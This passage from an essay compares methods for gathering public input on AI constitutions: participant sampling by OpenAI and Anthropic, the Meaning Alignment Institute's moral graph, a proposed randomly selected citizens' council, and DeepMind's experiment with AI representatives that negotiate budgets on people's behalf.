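
Because Huang and colleagues published the votes, outsiders can work out which rules would have entered the constitution if the researchers had kept 60 ideas instead of 95, or counted simple majorities. But they can't learn from the votes what the people who failed the screening questions would have said.

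OpenAI's claim about its participants is more modest. About a third of them lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population, and all of them could read English. OpenAI acknowledges the small sample and the selection bias, so its 80% figure applies only to these participants.

Anthropic claims to have consulted many traditions, which is a claim of diversity by the definitions used for the school's tasters. It doesn't claim to have matched the traditions' shares of any population. Its account doesn't list the groups or how many people came from each, so a reader can't tell whether one group sent a single scholar and another sent 15.

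### A graph of wiser values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticise the public vote for rewarding vague statements. Participants widely agreed that "The AI should always do the right thing", but this gives a model no help in a hard case. Their alternative, which they developed at the Meaning Alignment Institute, is a moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given situation. They build it in five steps:

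1. A participant picks a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. An AI interviewer asks what a chatbot should pay attention to when it answers.
2. The interviewer writes the answer on a "values card". One card might be about helping the girl find people with more life experience to talk to.
3. An AI model writes short stories about people who move from one card's value to another's.
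4. Other participants read three of these stories and judge whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority think so, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second.
5. PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages, scores each value by the arrows that point to it. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that itself has a high score.

The last step resembles the calculation of influence weights. Suppose participants judge value C wiser than both A and B, and value D wiser than C. C has two arrows pointing to it and D has only one, but with PageRank's usual settings D scores 41% and C 34%, because D's one arrow comes from C, which has two arrows of its own.

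The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, matched to the population on age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes. The graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows. It had only one small cycle of the kind that left the 23 voters in the earlier example without a clear winner. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value didn't come first.

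Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, even though the researchers had not decided in advance who counted as an expert. The method partly avoids the problem of finding moral experts, because participants judge the advice without knowing anyone's credentials. It still relies on the majority to recognise good advice.

The stories are a serious weakness because the researchers instructed the AI model to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. A fairer test would show some people a story in which the change goes the other way. If majorities approved of both directions, the arrows would reflect the storytelling more than the participants' values.

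The interviews also remove some conflict before anyone votes. When a participant starts with "Abortion is murder", the interviewer treats this as a slogan and asks about the personal choices and concerns behind it. The participant may be happy with the resulting card and still want the chatbot to discourage abortion. The graph would then omit that disagreement, making the high fairness ratings easier to achieve.

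### A council chosen at random

Participants in the public vote, the surveys and the moral graph relied on a company to act on their answers. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council whose decisions would have consequences. Its 100 members would be randomly selected Americans, representative of the country, serving for two years after three months of training.

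The council would choose three constitutions but would not draft them. Laboratories, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would assess how models trained on each candidate behave. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three chosen constitutions. Other companies would not have to use any of them.

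This comes much closer than the other methods to giving a small group authority, though only over what the government buys. Frazier expects the effects to spread, because few laboratories would give up federal contracts, and other large customers might want models that meet the same standard.

The result would depend heavily on how the council votes. Suppose 60 members favour one kind of constitution and 40 favour another. If each member has three votes and the highest totals win, the 60 can fill all three places. Under a proportional system in which 26 votes are enough for a place, the 40 would get one. The proportional system seems to fit the idea of offering several constitutions better, since the minority would have a model it could accept.

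The council would also depend on whoever supplies its information and options. Frazier would have AI experts from government and industry prepare the training, so laboratories might help teach the people who choose between their constitutions. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang call for a citizens' assembly independent of both laboratories and governments, although its subject would be how fast AI should advance. Frazier's council could gain some of that independence by having critics of the laboratories prepare half of the material.

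Recruitment would be difficult too. England's jury on assisted dying needed 7,000 invitations to fill 34 places, and two years is a far greater commitment. A lottery among the few people who can spare that much time would leave out many carers and people with inflexible work, unless the government paid members well and protected their jobs.

### Sending an AI representative

People who can't spare two years could have an AI model argue for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, published in November. They recruited 746 Americans through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and politics, and asked them to divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the choices included limiting government surveillance and requiring consent for the use of personal data.

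Each participant tried three ways of taking part, each on a different topic. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself. Participants rated their satisfaction with the three at 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10, respectively.

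Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure comes from a questionnaire participants filled in after each process. On the 10-point ratings, which compare the three processes directly, representatives closed only about half of the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points). Taking part in person also changed people's budgets slightly more (15.4 percentage points versus 13.9), so people who send a representative may learn a little less from the discussion.

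No participant debated with another human, and each final budget reflected the views of one real person and four invented people. The experiment is therefore evidence about how it feels to have an AI representative, but not about whether a group of AI representatives would reach a decision that suits the public.

A separate experiment with 5,947 simulated discussions suggests that the result could depend on how forcefully each person's agent negotiates. Agents moved the final budget closer to their person's wishes when they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for exact amounts. Speaking later also helped, as did using Claude rather than one of the four other models in the test. If people could choose their own agents, those who knew these tactics or could afford a better model would have more influence. A developer could limit the problem by giving everyone the same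 model, a fixed number of words and a random place in the speaking order.

An earlier part of the study may be more important for writing constitutions. The researchers ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people wrote policies in ordinary language instead of dividing a budget. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the result. The researchers switched to budgets to create real conflict, since money for one priority has to come from another. A constitution is also written in ordinary language, so AI representatives might settle on pleasant wording that hides what people disagree about. Making them choose between specific replies to the same difficult question would reveal the disagreement.
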